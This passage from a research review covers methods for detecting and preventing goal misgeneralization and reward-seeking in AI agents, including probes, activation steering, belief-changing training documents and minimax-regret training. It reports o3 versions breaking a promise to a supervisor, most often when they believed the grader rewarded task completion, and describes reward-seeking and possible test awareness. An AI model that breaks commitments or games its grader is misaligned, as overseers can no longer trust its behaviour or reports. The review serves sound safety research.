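The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map as if it were the real grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, compared with 87% on the true grid, so the decoded map was not a better guide to behavior overall. It was more informative about mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map.

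Suppose the goal is to the right and the model moves left. If the decoded map shows the goal on the left, the move makes sense for an agent that wants to reach the goal but is mistaken about its location. If the map correctly shows the goal on the right, that explanation fails, and a different goal or poor planning becomes more likely. By this reasoning, more than half of the model's errors look like mistaken beliefs. The true share may be lower, because the probe also makes mistakes, and some of them will happen to produce a map that fits the wrong move. Comparing the decoded maps with maps that have similar errors in random places would show how often this happens.

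In another case from the same study, the model behaved more as if it had a different goal. Some grids contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its few suboptimal moves were toward the key. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of them past a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

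This resembles the agent in keys and chests that collected keys it did not need. But the language model might instead have represented a locked door that did not exist. A decoded map showing a door would favor this explanation, while an accurate map would favor a learned tendency to seek keys. The probe could not distinguish these explanations because it had no label for keys or doors. It is also unclear whether the model used the decoded map at all, since edits to single layers did not change its moves.

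### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can also change a model's beliefs and observe how its behavior responds. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this approach to test for *reward-seeking*, the tendency of a model to do what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that shares the developers' aims, so training is consistent with either goal.

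Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents had to cover both parties because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that the leadership wanted the same thing. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and choose whatever it thought the evaluator wanted.

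Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%, so the model became much more sensitive to what the grader rewards during training.

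Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

This test is still behavioral, so it shows that the model's choices depend on its beliefs about the grader, but not whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also cite internal evidence from Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Linear probes showed that the model represents training environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. Steering its activations away from the representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

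### What a detection test needs

A sound test for a wrong goal has five parts. For the maze agent, they would be as follows.

1. Researchers name the candidate goals in advance, such as "cheese" and "corner". Otherwise they can describe almost any pattern as a goal afterward.
2. They build situations in which the candidates call for different moves, such as mazes with the cheese at the bottom left.
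3. They decode the agent's view of the situation, to check that it has not simply overlooked the cheese.
4. They edit the representation of one candidate and check for the predicted effect. Moving the cheese signal should redirect a mouse that wants cheese but not one that wants the corner.
5. They predict what the agent will do in situations they have not yet used.

The table applies these requirements to the main experiments on goals and plans.

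| Agent | Candidates named | Situations separate them | State decoded | Edit has predicted effect | Checked on unseen situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Yes | Yes | Value estimate only | Not tried | Yes; critic's goal did not predict the actor |
| Cheese maze | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Sokoban | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mazes with colored shapes | Yes | Yes | No | Not tried | Yes |
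| GPT-OSS-20B in grids | Yes | Only with the key | Yes, but not the key | No, for single layers | Yes |
| Versions of o3 | Yes | Yes | No | Changed beliefs by training instead | Yes |

The cheese maze work comes closest to meeting all five requirements, but its edits worked only partly for the cheese and did not establish how the network represents the corner. The Sokoban experiments have the strongest edits but did not test rival goals.

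None of these experiments found a harmful wrong goal before behavior revealed it. Two uncovered something that ordinary behavior had not shown. The CoinRun critic had a proxy goal, though that goal did not govern the actor. The Sokoban network favors the route it completes first, which is harmless in normal play.

A better candidate comes from Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents that choose actions with a readable decision tree, based on quantities such as the distance between two objects. Inspecting these agents revealed the previously unknown problem that an agent can position its paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. This works because the built-in opponent always follows the ball. Ordinary deep agents had a similar weakness and failed to catch the ball when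 the researchers hid the opponent, even though maps of which parts of the screen influenced those agents had looked sensible.

This is good evidence that reading an agent can expose a hidden dependence, but it doesn't quite show that the agent has a wrong goal. An agent that watches the opponent may still be trying to return the ball but have a poor way of locating it. If it can no longer play when the opponent disappears, Langosco and colleagues would call that a capability failure. Delfosse and colleagues also designed their agents to be readable and chose the quantities themselves, so the result may not carry over to the activations of an ordinary network. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise uses a readable decision tree to detect goal misgeneralization, in a grid where the goal was always in the top right corner during training. That grid was a standard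 test for this failure, so the researchers knew what to look for.

Naming the candidates is probably the hardest requirement. Someone who tested the yellow-line agents for "color" and "shape" would probably not have listed "bright in the green channel". Internal methods make the second requirement somewhat easier to meet, because a researcher can show a frozen network a picture of a new situation without letting the agent act in it, or move the cheese signal while the real cheese stays in the corner. This would be useful for an agent whose mistakes are dangerous, but someone still has to think of the situation.

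### Removing the ambiguity in training

Designers could avoid much of this work by training the agent in situations that separate the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so without identifying the proxy goal. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly on the true goal.

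Ordinary training maximizes average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 in average return. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that misgeneralization is possible whenever the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the misgeneralized one is no larger than training's margin of error.

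Their alternative uses *regret*, the gap between the best possible return in a level $\theta$ and the return the policy actually gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

In *minimax regret* training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to reduce it. A corner-seeking mouse has zero regret when the cheese is in the corner and high regret when it is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing levels with the cheese elsewhere until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of zero, the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, and therefore in any mix of those levels it meets later.

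The tests used three grid games. When the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the intended goal. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In the most successful version, the adversary could modify levels and had access to the best possible return in each. This version worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

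In practice, the best possible return is usually unknown. When the same adversary estimated it from the highest return the agent had achieved in a level, training with that adversary worked less well than ordinary training on a version of keys and chests. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent seldom got a high return by luck, and the adversary underestimated the agent's regret. The methods also worked less well when distinguishing levels were extremely rare or absent, unless the adversary's modifications could create them.

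With this approach, researchers need a wide enough range of levels and a reward that is correct in all of them, but they don't need to name the wrong goal. The approach can't distinguish between goals that earn the same reward in every level. Regret is a shortfall in reward, so an agent that seeks the grader's approval has no regret wherever it earns the maximum reward. Højmark and colleagues likewise warn that a wider range of training situations may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that predicts its grader correctly earns high reward in all of them. To detect reward-seeking, researchers would still have to change what the model believes about the grader or edit its representation of the grader.
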